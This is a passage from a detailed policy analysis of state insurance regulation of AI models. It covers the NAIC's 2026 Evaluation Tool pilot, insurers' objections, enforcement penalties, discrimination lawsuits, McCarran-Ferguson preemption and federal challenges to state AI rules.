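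In its inventory, the insurer rates the model's risk as "moderate" because underwriters review the difficult cases. Exhibit C is for high-risk models, so this rating would exempt the insurer from filling it in. The examiner asks for the exhibit anyway, because the model decides 70% of applications by itself and the rating is supposed to describe the risk before any controls, including human review.

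| The insurer's answer | What concerns the examiner | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| B: The program covers AI complaints, but no page number | There may be no written procedure | Complaint records, matched to the model's decisions |
| C: Version 4 launched in February 2026, last test in October 2025 | The test may have covered version 3 | Test results for version 4, or a new test |
| C: "We monitor for unfair discrimination" | No method or result | The method, data and findings |
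| C: A vendor built the model, and the insurer cannot modify it | The insurer may be unable to correct a fault | The contract, and the plan for stopping the model |
| D: A vendor's credit-based score | Possible proxy for race | The number of applicants whose risk class the score changed |

The examiner also asks how often underwriters disagreed with the model, and the insurer reports that they changed 12 of its 6,000 recommendations, or 0.2%. The model may be very good, or its reviewers may rarely question it. To find out, the examiner gives underwriters 200 of the same applications without the model's recommendations. They choose a different risk class from the model's for 30 of them, or 15%. The insurer's human review is therefore much weaker than its answers suggested, though the test does not show whether the model or the underwriters were right.

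To test for racial disparities, the examiner would also need applicants' names and addresses, so that the state could estimate race with BIFSG.

### The 2026 pilot

The February plan listed ten pilot states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The pilot was due to start in January but began in March. It was scheduled to run through September, although the NAIC warned that some states might not finish by then.

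The NAIC does not seem to have published how many insurers took part or how many there were of each type. The plan was to include property and casualty, life, and health insurers. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten insurance companies would participate, but the February list had ten states, so the figure probably refers to states.

Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) reported that pilot states generally sent their questions to domestic insurers. This is practical because an insurer's home state supervises it most closely, but it leaves out some of the biggest companies. State Farm and Allstate, for example, have their main auto insurers in Illinois, which was not a pilot state.

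Some states added the Evaluation Tool to a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire. The NAIC (2026) recorded in its June 1 minutes that some states were reviewing answers to Exhibits A and B and that at least one had reached Exhibit C. Others had sent nothing yet because they were waiting for an examination to begin. After three months, few states had reached the detailed questions about individual models.

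Regulators' public comments on the tool were positive. Coral Manning of Wisconsin said it had let states adapt their questions to individual companies, and Nicole Crockett of Florida credited strong collaboration between states. Both represented pilot states, so their approval is not independent evidence that the tool works.

Insurers could respond to a central survey until September 30, but no results appear to be public. The changes that NAIC staff made for version 5.0 reflect some of the insurers' experience. According to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, companies often received several exhibits at once because the states were testing the whole document. The staff added an example of when an examiner should ask for less and made several implied requests explicit, including the request for a model inventory.

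The published material does not show whether any insurer's answers were wrong, whether an examiner found a violation, or whether anyone changed a model as a result. Before the pilot, regulators said some information might stay confidential, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. They could still publish totals, such as the number of models that lacked a recent test, without naming companies.

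### From the first draft to the planned vote

The NAIC released the first draft in July 2025 and took comments until September 5, according to Insurance Business' *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot*. In December, regulators held a half-day session to discuss the second version with interested parties and edit it live on screen, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025).

| Version | Date | Stage |
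|---|---|---|
| First draft | July 2025 | Comments until September 5 |
| 2.0 | November 5, 2025 | Live editing on December 7 |
| 3.0 and 4.0 | Winter 2025–26 | Revisions before the pilot |
| 5.0 | August 31, 2026 | 30-day comment period planned for September |
| 6.0 | Planned for October 2026 | 14-day comment period |
| 7.0 | Planned for November 2026 | Possible vote at the Fall National Meeting |

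The February draft already defined machine learning as a part of AI but left unclear whether GLMs counted, and Version 5.0 clarifies that they do. This suggests a smaller change than the broadening of the pilot's scope that Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported on September 17, 2026.

Several commenters asked regulators to leave GLMs out. Including them is the better choice for underwriting and pricing, because simple models can contain proxies too. Exhibit A's separate columns for GLMs also make the burden manageable, since a regulator interested only in newer systems can see how many an insurer has and ignore the GLMs.

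The NAIC does not appear to have published a decision from its November meeting. The August schedule called for a vote on version 7.0 of the Evaluation Tool, but neither that version nor version 6.0 seems to be public, so the tool is best treated as a draft. States can use it without the NAIC's approval because their examination powers already allow them to ask its questions.

### Insurers' objections

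In February 2026, trade groups generally supported a pilot but wanted to know how states would choose the companies. They had been more critical two months earlier, when they said in a joint letter that the industry was "significantly concerned about the lack of detail and guidance" on the pilot, as JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* reported. ACLI wanted regulators to develop the tool more thoroughly before trying it on companies. The lack of detail was a weak reason for delay, because a pilot is meant to expose unclear questions, but it was a fair reason not to penalize companies for misunderstanding a draft.

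The burden depends partly on how many models regulators ask about. An insurer with 40 models, eight of them high-risk, would give 120 answers in Exhibit C if regulators asked only about the high-risk models, and 600 if they asked about all of them. A company represented by the American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted regulators to limit Exhibits A and D to high-risk systems as well. Limiting Exhibit A would defeat its purpose, because an examiner needs the whole inventory to see whether the insurer has rated its models' risk sensibly.

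ACLI objected to counting "indirect" effects, which would bring in AI features embedded in common products, and the NAIC removed the word "indirectly" from the questions. ACLI also wanted to drop Exhibit D, but the NAIC kept it. Other commenters pointed out that insurers cannot trace the training data of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Version 5.0 has no specific exception for this problem. An honest answer of "unknown" would still be useful to an examiner, who could then concentrate on testing the model's output.

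Large insurance groups may reasonably worry about overlapping requests from different states. Pilot states coordinated to avoid sending duplicate requests to companies in the same group. Under version 5.0, an insurer can point to answers it has already given another state, and a regulator "may accept" them if they are current and applicable, but can also refuse. States that coordinate on one questionnaire can still send others. California took part in the pilot and then announced its own AI survey in November, with questions about governance and vendors that resemble those in Exhibit B.

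The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) supported a consistent tool because it could help both regulators and insurers. Consistency is harder when every state can rewrite the questions. A shared core with optional additions would keep most of the states' flexibility and let insurers reuse more of their answers.

Lindsey Stephani of NAMIC said insurers wanted clearer terms and a narrower scope. Commenters asked for definitions of bias, materiality and high risk. In response, the NAIC defined direct consumer impact and explained how to use materiality, but it still lets each insurer set the criteria for a high-risk model. Regulators can ask for the insurer's risk assessment, and they can now use the inventory to find models whose risk the insurer has rated too low.

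Two of the new definitions may make that harder. Version 5.0 defines materiality as the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position, and inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before controls. Both definitions follow the NAIC's handbook for financial examiners. If a model wrongly charged 3,000 customers an extra $200 each, the $600,000 total would barely affect a large insurer's finances, but the overcharge would matter a great deal to the customers. Exhibit C also covers models that could cause adverse consumer outcomes, but insurers are told to consider materiality when they decide which models are high-risk.

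Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told regulators that companies doubted whether one tool could serve both financial and market conduct examinations. ACLI wanted to remove the financial questions because the model bulletin deals with consumer outcomes. The NAIC kept both sets. Both are worth asking because a faulty pricing model can overcharge some customers and undercharge others by enough to weaken the insurer. But the two harms need separate thresholds, such as a dollar amount for the insurer's finances and a number of affected customers for consumer harm.

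### Whether departments have the staff

State insurance departments have long employed actuaries, accountants and examiners, but testing an ensemble or a language model requires different skills from reading a GLM filing. There seems to be no public count of regulators with those skills, so the evidence on how many have them is indirect.

One official aim of the pilot was to identify what further training regulators needed. Participating staff had several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, and met almost weekly to compare experiences. This shows that the states took the problem seriously, and also that many examiners were learning the subject while they used the questionnaire. In summer 2025, many outside stakeholders had told the NAIC that its working group had limited capacity and should concentrate on learning how insurers use AI.

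Regulators appear to be weakest at testing for discrimination. Colorado and the District of Columbia used the same outside firm, ORCAA, for work on algorithmic bias. Hiring specialists makes sense for a small department that needs them only occasionally, and a state can often charge the cost to the insurer being examined. But the department still needs someone who can choose the right test and recognize a poor one.

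Checking governance takes less technical skill. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best advised regulators in August to look for evidence that an insurer's controls had led to changes. If monitoring found a model was drifting, the insurer should be able to show that it adjusted a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. If it claims human oversight, it should be able to give an example of a person overruling the model. An experienced examiner with no training in data science can ask for both kinds of evidence. Imsirovic said companies usually answered governance questions by saying a human was in the loop, but he had seen little documentation.

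Examiners also depend on insurers to know which AI models they have. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, told the working group that companies may not be able to identify all of them. An incomplete inventory can therefore be an honest mistake, and an examiner who works only from the insurer's list will not find the missing models. Examiners could find some of them by comparing the list with vendor invoices, software contracts and the steps in a sample of real applications.

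AI agents will require more skill to inspect, because their behavior depends on their tools and permissions as well as the underlying model. Examiners would have to check whether the insurer had tested those permissions, logged the agent's actions and kept a way to reverse them. Version 5.0 defines agentic AI and includes a broad question about autonomy and reversibility, but Exhibit C has no question about an agent's permissions or action logs. Imsirovic said most insurers' agents were still in early pilots.

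## Penalties, lawsuits and federal limits on state power

When an examiner finds that an insurer's model breaks insurance law, the state insurance department can reject the insurer's rates, order it to stop the violation, make it refund premiums, fine it or revoke its license. No department seems to have publicly fined an insurer under the new AI rules. Since December 2025, the federal government has contested states' power to regulate AI, although a 1945 federal law gives state insurance rules more protection than most other state laws have.

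### From a refused filing to a lost license

When a state insurance department refuses a rate filing, the insurer can lose more money than it would from a fine. Suppose an insurer that collects $100 million a year in premiums needs a 6% increase to keep up with claims. Each month that the department holds up the filing costs the insurer about $500,000. The insurer may be able to end the delay by removing a disputed variable, so the department can get a model changed without imposing a formal penalty.

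Section 10-4-418 of the Colorado Revised Statutes sets out a procedure for challenging property and casualty rates already in use. The commissioner first describes the problem in a written notice and gives the insurer at least ten days to correct it. If the insurer doesn't, or if the commissioner has good cause to think the violation is willful, the next step is a public hearing. After the hearing, the commissioner can forbid the insurer to use the rate in new contracts and can order refunds with simple interest of up to 18% a year. If the violation was willful, the insurer can lose its license for that class of insurance.

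If a faulty model overcharged 3,000 drivers by $200 each and the hearing began a year later, the insurer might have to pay each driver up to $236, or $708,000 in total. The calculation is harder if the model raised Black customers' premiums through a proxy. The statute provides for refunds of "excess premium" but contains no method for measuring the excess when a rate is discriminatory without being too high overall.

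SB21-169 is more lenient because it gives insurers time to remedy a discriminatory model. As codified in the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), it also lets them use data and models that the Colorado Division of Insurance has already found not to be unfairly discriminatory. Under *C.R.S. Section 10-1-310*, the commissioner can suspend part of a fine and reinstate it if the insurer does not fix the violations.

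### What a fine costs

Section 10-3-1108 of the Colorado Revised Statutes lets the commissioner fine an insurer for an unfair practice only if the insurer broke a specific statute, rule or order. For any other unfair practice, the commissioner can only order the insurer to stop. A state with this wording could not fine an insurer just for ignoring a bulletin, but Colorado's AI requirements are in a regulation, so an insurer that breaks them can be fined.

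The table compares Colorado's amounts with those in California's unfair practices law and in the NAIC's model law on unfair trade practices, which many states have adapted. The last column assumes that each of the 3,000 overcharges counts as a separate violation in a single year.

| Law | Maximum per violation | Limit on the total | Maximum for 3,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, ordinary violation | $3,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
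| Colorado, if the insurer knew or should have known | $30,000 | $750,000 a year | $750,000 |
| California, ordinary violation | $5,000 | None | $15 million |
| California, willful violation | $10,000 | None | $30 million |
| NAIC model law, ordinary violation | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| NAIC model law, flagrant violation | $25,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Caps make fines a weak deterrent against software mistakes, which can affect thousands of people at once. In Colorado, the fine for an ordinary violation reaches the cap after ten customers, so overcharging 3,000 people brings the same fine as overcharging ten. The insurer in the example gained $600,000 from its mistake, and the largest ordinary fine is 5% of that, so the refund order matters more than the fine.

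California does not cap total penalties, but its commissioner decides what counts as a single act, and multiple inadvertent mistakes in issuing or servicing policies count as one. At $5,000 per act, a coding error that affected 3,000 customers might cost an insurer $5,000 or $15 million, depending mostly on whether the commissioner accepts that it was inadvertent.

Colorado's higher fines apply if the insurer "reasonably should have known" about the violation. Insurers therefore gain less by not testing their models, especially once the Division adopts a testing rule. An insurer that ignored such a rule would struggle to argue that it could not have known what the test would show.

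### The enforcement record

In May 2025, lawyers at Holland & Knight wrote that there did not yet appear to be significant enforcement of the model bulletin or the states' related guidance. No order, fine or settlement since then seems to be based on those texts or on Colorado's AI regulation.

The lack of public cases does not show that insurers comply. Regulators spent much of 2026 learning to use the Evaluation Tool, examinations can take more than a year, and departments may settle small problems without publishing anything. Colorado's Division used to report to legislators each year on any rate changes that resulted from SB21-169, but that duty expired in July 2025. The act still allows the commissioner to publish totals that do not identify insurers, such as how many submitted a corrective plan.

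In January 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the most prominent public case about insurers' use of outside data. He sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had secretly collected people's driving data through software in phone apps, and that insurers used the data to set premiums. The case depends mainly on whether drivers consented, so a ruling could limit how insurers obtain driving data without deciding whether the resulting scores are fair.

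### Price optimization as a precedent

States have used bulletins before to stop a pricing practice called price optimization, in which an insurer predicts how customers will react to a higher price and charges more to those unlikely to leave. Suppose two drivers have the same expected claims and the same ordinary premium of $1,000. One compares prices every year and pays $1,000. The other has renewed for a decade without looking elsewhere, so the insurer charges her $1,080.

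Maryland's insurance department told insurers in an October 2014 bulletin that price optimization was unfairly discriminatory. Ohio, California and Florida issued similar notices in 2015, and more than a dozen jurisdictions had done so by the end of that year. Regulators did not need new statutes, because the practice fails the traditional test of actuarial fairness. Auto and home insurers also had to file their rates, so a department could ask about the practice and refuse a filing that relied on it. Maryland rejected an Allstate rating plan on those grounds.

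The precedent is good evidence that a bulletin can work when the statute behind it clearly forbids the practice and the department sees the prices. It is less helpful for proxies, because a credit score that predicts claims passes the traditional test. A department that refused the score as a proxy for race would need a different legal basis. Life insurance also poses a visibility problem, since most states never receive insurers' underwriting models in a filing.

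Even price optimization was hard to define. Insurers have always rounded factors and limited how fast a customer's premium can rise, partly to keep customers. A regulator who sees only the final factors may not be able to tell whether a limit protects people from sudden increases or keeps loyal customers' prices high.

### Why customers can rarely sue

A Colorado driver who thinks a model has overcharged her can ask her insurer in writing to review how it applied the rate to her. If the insurer refuses or does not act within 30 days, she can complain to the commissioner and request a hearing.

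Going to court is much harder. Most states leave enforcement of their unfair trade practice laws mainly to the commissioner. Colorado's law, which includes SB21-169, creates a private right to sue only over the unreasonable delay or denial of a claim. A bulletin gives a plaintiff even less basis for a suit.

Many courts apply the filed rate doctrine, under which a customer cannot recover damages for paying a rate that the insurer properly filed with its regulator. They reason that judges should not replace the regulator's judgment with their own, and that a customer who won would pay less than others for the same policy. A judge may also wait for the regulator to act first. In 2016, a federal judge paused a class action that accused Allstate of price optimization in California so that the state's insurance commissioner could consider the question.

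Plaintiffs in private lawsuits also have trouble getting evidence, because SB21-169 bars them from obtaining or using the documents that insurers give the Division. This protects insurers that report problems honestly, but it also keeps the test results from the people with the strongest reason to look for discrimination.

Federal civil rights law provides little protection against discrimination in auto or life insurance. Section 1981, the main federal statute on race discrimination in contracts, requires proof of intent, and intent is hard to prove when a model has no data on race. But courts have applied the Fair Housing Act to home insurance, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court confirmed that people can sue under that act for disparate impact.

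### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm under the Fair Housing Act in December 2022, and a second Black homeowner later joined the case. The case concerns how State Farm handles claims, not how it prices policies. Huskey alleges that the company uses algorithms to identify potentially fraudulent or complex claims, and that Black homeowners face more scrutiny and longer delays as a result.

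The plaintiffs had no access to State Farm's software, so they relied on a survey of about 800 of its customers in the Midwest, roughly 650 of them white and 150 Black. Black customers were 39% more likely to say they had to submit extra paperwork and 20% more likely to report at least three conversations with employees before receiving payment. In their complaint, the plaintiffs also describe fraud-detection tools from outside vendors and argue that such tools can use data that stand in for race.

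The survey is evidence of a difference in treatment but provides little evidence of its cause. Respondents may have misremembered their claims, and the two groups may have had different kinds of damage. Employees could also have caused the delays without an algorithm.

In September 2023, the federal court in Chicago let the main disparate impact claim proceed, which covers discrimination in the terms of housing or in related services. The court dismissed two other claims, one under the act's provision on making housing unavailable and the other under its provision on real estate transactions such as loans. It did not decide whether State Farm discriminated, because at that stage the plaintiffs only had to show that their account was plausible. In 2025, the case was still in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, and no verdict or settlement appears to be public.

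Discovery may give the plaintiffs information that customers overcharged by a pricing model rarely get, including which tools the insurer used and how they affected each group. But a victory for Huskey would not automatically help someone challenging a home insurance price, because a different federal law is often an obstacle to such challenges.

### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

In 1944, the Supreme Court held that insurance is interstate commerce, which meant that federal statutes could override state insurance laws. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Its central rule is that "no Act of Congress shall be construed to invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal act "specifically relates" to that business. Lawyers call this reverse preemption because federal law normally prevails over state law.

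A state law survives a federal statute under this rule if it meets three conditions:

- The federal statute does not specifically relate to the business of insurance.
- The state enacted its law for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance.
- Applying the federal statute would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law.

Suppose Congress banned states from enforcing any law on AI for three years and did not mention insurance. Colorado's regulation on auto insurers' external data would meet all three conditions and remain in force. A Colorado law on AI that applied equally to employers, banks and insurers would probably fail the second condition, so the ban would override it even when the state enforced it against an insurer.

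The first condition is easy for Congress to remove. In a 1996 case about banks that sold insurance in small towns, the Supreme Court held that a federal law can specifically relate to insurance even if most of it concerns something else. A general AI law would probably meet that test if one sentence in it named insurance underwriting and pricing.

Lawyers disagree most about the second condition. In JD Supra's *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland list three factors the Supreme Court uses to identify the business of insurance: whether the practice transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether only companies in the insurance industry engage in it. No single factor is decisive. Underwriting and pricing fit well, but the lawyers warn that marketing, fraud detection, corporate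 governance and data processing may not.

By that test, parts of the states' AI rules seem unprotected, since SB21-169 covers marketing and the model bulletin deals largely with governance. However, the three factors come from cases about insurers' exemption from antitrust law, and in 1993 the Supreme Court held that the clause protecting state laws is broader than that exemption. A rule requiring insurers to keep records of their pricing models could therefore be protected because its purpose is to control pricing, even though keeping records is not itself insurance. The NAIC's proposed registry of data vendors would be harder to defend, since vendors do not insure anyone.

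The third condition can protect insurers from lawsuits by their customers. Patrick Ojo, a Texas homeowner, sued Farmers under the Fair Housing Act because its credit scoring raised his premium and, he said, had a disparate impact on minorities. In 2011, in answer to a question from the federal court hearing the case, the Texas Supreme Court said that state law allowed insurers to use race-neutral credit scores even if they had such an impact. The federal claim failed because it would have impaired that state policy.

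The outcome may differ where state law also forbids the discrimination. In 1992, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin let a Fair Housing Act case about home insurance in Milwaukee proceed because it found that a federal ban does not impair a state ban that it duplicates. By that reasoning, a state that prohibits proxies in pricing makes it easier for its homeowners to bring federal lawsuits.

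### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register, objects that different rules in each state make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. Its example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results". That law is the state's general AI Act of 2024, not SB21-169.

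Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state AI laws, and White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was to leave certain state laws in place, including those on child safety, but the order did not include insurance among its examples.

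Five days later, the NAIC expressed "deep concern" in its *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (2025). It feared that the order could cover insurers' routine analytical tools and keep regulators from addressing risks in rate setting and underwriting, "even when no true AI is involved". This worry is reasonable because some definitions of AI include generalized linear models. The NAIC asked the administration to at least affirm that states regulate AI in insurance. It also described its model bulletin as "requiring" insurers to adopt written AI programs, which overstates the force of an interpretive text.

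Lawyers who advise insurers were calmer about the December 2025 executive order. Kathleen Birrane, Maryland's former insurance commissioner, wrote in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers* (2025) that she expected it to have a minimal effect on rules directed only at AI in the business of insurance. Sullivan & Cromwell concluded in a July presentation, *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), that the order "does not (and cannot) preempt state law", because that power must come from Congress.

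Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes* notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act does not directly protect states from an executive order, because an order is not an act of Congress. This matters little in practice because the order cannot override a state law by itself, and any federal statute the administration relied on would be an act of Congress and so subject to McCarran-Ferguson.

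### What the agencies have done since

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit to block Colorado's AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI. Levy (2026) overlooks the case in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, which reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law.

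No court ruled on the arguments. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). What appears to be the new law's text, from the Colorado General Assembly, lists insurance underwriting and pricing among the decisions it covers. The 2024 act had treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to SB21-169, so the lawsuit did not really concern the state's insurance rules.

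The Commerce Department has been slower. Its list of onerous laws was due in March 2026 but had still not appeared when Sullivan & Cromwell reported on it on July 16. The department also missed the March 11 deadline for its broadband policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'*. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* reports that the department later postponed guidance on most uses of the remaining money until it knew the cost of connecting more homes, which could take about nine months.

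Even without a list, the threat may have had an effect. Several state legislators reportedly dropped or slowed AI bills because they feared losing broadband money. An insurance commissioner issuing a bulletin has less reason to worry, but a legislature considering a new insurance statute might hesitate.

On July 1, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. State insurance rules have an additional defense because the McCarran-Ferguson Act applies the FTC Act to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. This helps explain why the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sees minimal risk to insurance regulation from the FTC.

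None of these actions singled out a state's insurance rules, and no federal lawsuit against those rules appears to be public.

### The constitutional arguments

If the Justice Department sued over a state insurance rule, it could not rely on the order's interstate commerce argument. Courts normally strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade far exceeds its benefit to the state. But Congress can waive that limit, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that the McCarran-Ferguson Act had done so for state regulation of insurance. The expense of complying with 50 sets of rules would therefore not make them unconstitutional.

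The equal protection argument is more serious, because Congress cannot waive the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court applied the amendment to insurance in 1985, when it struck down an Alabama tax that favored local insurers. In the xAI case, the Justice Department argued that a duty to prevent disparate outcomes "effectively requires" companies to use race and sex when they build models. It compared this to university admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled against racial preferences in 2023, and said that helping one group in such "zero-sum" decisions hurts another.

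Sullivan & Cromwell warns that insurance rules with similar duties could face similar challenges. Colorado's regulation would be an obvious target because it requires insurers to detect and remedy unfair discrimination by race. Lowering premiums for some customers can also raise them for others, as Washington State's ban on credit-based pricing showed.

States can make a good case for testing because an insurer that estimates race only to check its prices does not use the estimate to set them, and so treats no customer differently. The Supreme Court also allowed remedies that remove a harmful practice by race-neutral means in its 2015 housing decision, though it warned against racial targets. Replacing credit scores with hard-braking data for all customers is race-neutral in form, but the government could object that the insurer chose braking data because of its racial effects.

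A rule that forced premiums to be equal across racial groups would be the hardest to defend against an equal protection challenge. Colorado's statute requires less, because it allows a negative outcome that does not exceed the reasonable correlation with losses. The Division's draft test is more vulnerable because it does not account for losses and uses a fixed 5% difference as one of its triggers. Courts have not settled how equal protection applies to rules of this kind.

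### Federal changes on disparate impact

The federal government has also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing laws on that basis. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose method of estimating race has been adapted by insurance regulators, proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to delete its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act.

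These changes do not repeal the Fair Housing Act, so Huskey's lawsuit can continue without the department's rule. But judges may find such cases harder to decide, since the rule sets out what each side has to prove. Private plaintiffs also lose the help of a federal agency that, unlike them, can investigate an insurer before filing a case.

State insurance law does not depend on federal enforcement, so Colorado and New York can keep their standards. But the April 2025 order also directed the attorney general to consider whether state laws that impose disparate impact liability are preempted by federal law or unconstitutional. In an insurance case, the McCarran-Ferguson Act would be a strong defense against a preemption claim but no defense against a constitutional challenge.

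### Which steps need an act of Congress

| Federal step | Needs Congress? | Effect on insurance rules |
|---|---|---|
| List "onerous" state AI laws | No | None by itself |
| Withhold broadband money | No, if the existing grant law allows the condition | Pressure on legislatures |
| Sue a state under the Constitution | No, but the government has to win in court | Could end a rule that relies on race |
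| Issue an FTC policy statement | No | Little, because state law already regulates insurance |
| Stop federal enforcement of disparate impact | No | Fewer federal cases, with state law unchanged |
| Override state rules on AI in underwriting and pricing | Yes, in a statute that specifically relates to insurance | Could end the rules it covers |

The strongest argument for a national law is consistency. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that states could adopt different definitions of AI products. He said the costs would fall most heavily on small businesses, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Insurers already face some of this inconsistency. An insurer that uses the same driving score in three states may need a signed report in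 Colorado, a certification in Connecticut and a search for alternatives in New York.

States reply that they have regulated insurance for more than 150 years and that AI does not change insurers' duties to their customers, as the NAIC argues in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026). The National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, adopted a similar position in April in its *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). A federal law that removed the states' rules without creating a federal insurance regulator would also leave nobody with the staff or rate filings needed to replace those rules.

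Congress has shown little interest in going that far. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The NAIC had argued that state insurance laws would reverse preempt a general moratorium, but admitted that insurers and regulators would face legal ambiguity until a court ruled. A House draft bill in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban on state laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Another bill, the McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act, would strengthen the states. Representative Troy Downing introduced it in January, and it would abolish the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, as the NAIC noted in *'McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act' Reaffirms State-Based Insurance Regulation* (2026).

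Some regulators want to strengthen their position before Congress acts. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, told Ross (2026) of S&P Global Market Intelligence that an NAIC model law on AI would help preserve the states' power. A statute would have a clearer claim to protection than a bulletin, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects laws that a state has "enacted". But Carlton Fields points out that bulletins rest on general insurance statutes that do not mention AI, so a federal ban on state AI laws might not cover them. A state that passed an AI statute for insurers would give up that advantage.

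The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. It would not affect generally applicable laws, or rules for companies that deploy or use AI, as most insurers do. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, wants to preserve any state law that protects people more than the federal law does. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a bill with that protection more likely to advance there.

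The bill could still affect insurers that build their own pricing models and vendors that sell scores, if courts read "developer" broadly enough to include them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably protect a state's rules on an insurer's own model, because the bill does not appear to be aimed at insurance. A state would have a much weaker claim to that protection if it required the maker of a general-purpose language model to register because insurers use it.

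## Whether insurance rules are a workable template for other sectors

Any company could keep the records that insurance regulators ask for, and any regulator could send out a version of the NAIC's questionnaire, but checking the answers would be harder in other sectors. State insurance departments can license companies, examine their records and review many of their prices, and few other regulators can do all three. Legislatures gave the departments these powers long before AI.

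### What needs no insurance law

Suppose the 22-year-old driver from the earlier examples applies for a car loan and a job. A model at the bank sets her interest rate, and another at the employer ranks her résumé. Both companies could keep an inventory of their models that lists the version, purpose and data sources of each. They could make a named officer responsible for them, keep test results and write audit rights into their vendors' contracts. Most of the Evaluation Tool's questions about individual models would also fit, since a bank, like an insurer, knows who developed its model and when it was last tested.

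Insurance regulators have discussed two more tools that would transfer easily. One is the model card, a short standard description of how a system works, what data it uses and what risks it poses. The other is a four-level risk scale, from low to unacceptable, which regulators were developing in April 2026, according to Hilton.

These requirements would be easy for other sectors to copy because they mostly ask a company to write down what it does. But a careless inventory is hard to tell from a good one without checking it against the company's actual systems.

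### What lending and hiring would lack

| | Insurance | Lending | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| License that a regulator can revoke | Yes | Banks and many other lenders | Not for most employers |
| Routine examinations | Yes | Yes for banks, less often for other lenders | No |
| Prices filed with a regulator | Mostly auto and home | Generally no | Not applicable |
| Results to compare with predictions | Claims | Repayments by approved borrowers | Performance of people hired |
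| Records of race | Rare | Most mortgages, few other loans | Many large employers |

Lending is the closer match, because bank examiners already have the power to inspect a bank's models. The main thing lending lacks is a rate filing. A bank can change how it sets interest rates without first showing a regulator, so an examiner would find a mistake only after borrowers had signed. In this respect, lending resembles life insurance more than auto insurance.

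Lenders also have less evidence than insurers about whether their predictions are right. An auto insurer usually charges a risky driver more and then sees whether she has an accident, but a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 5% for 700 applicants and 20% for another 300, so the lender approves the first group and rejects the second. The approved group defaults at 5%, as predicted. If only 6% of the rejected group would have defaulted, the lender turned away 300 people who were almost as reliable as its customers, and it could not discover the error from its repayment records.

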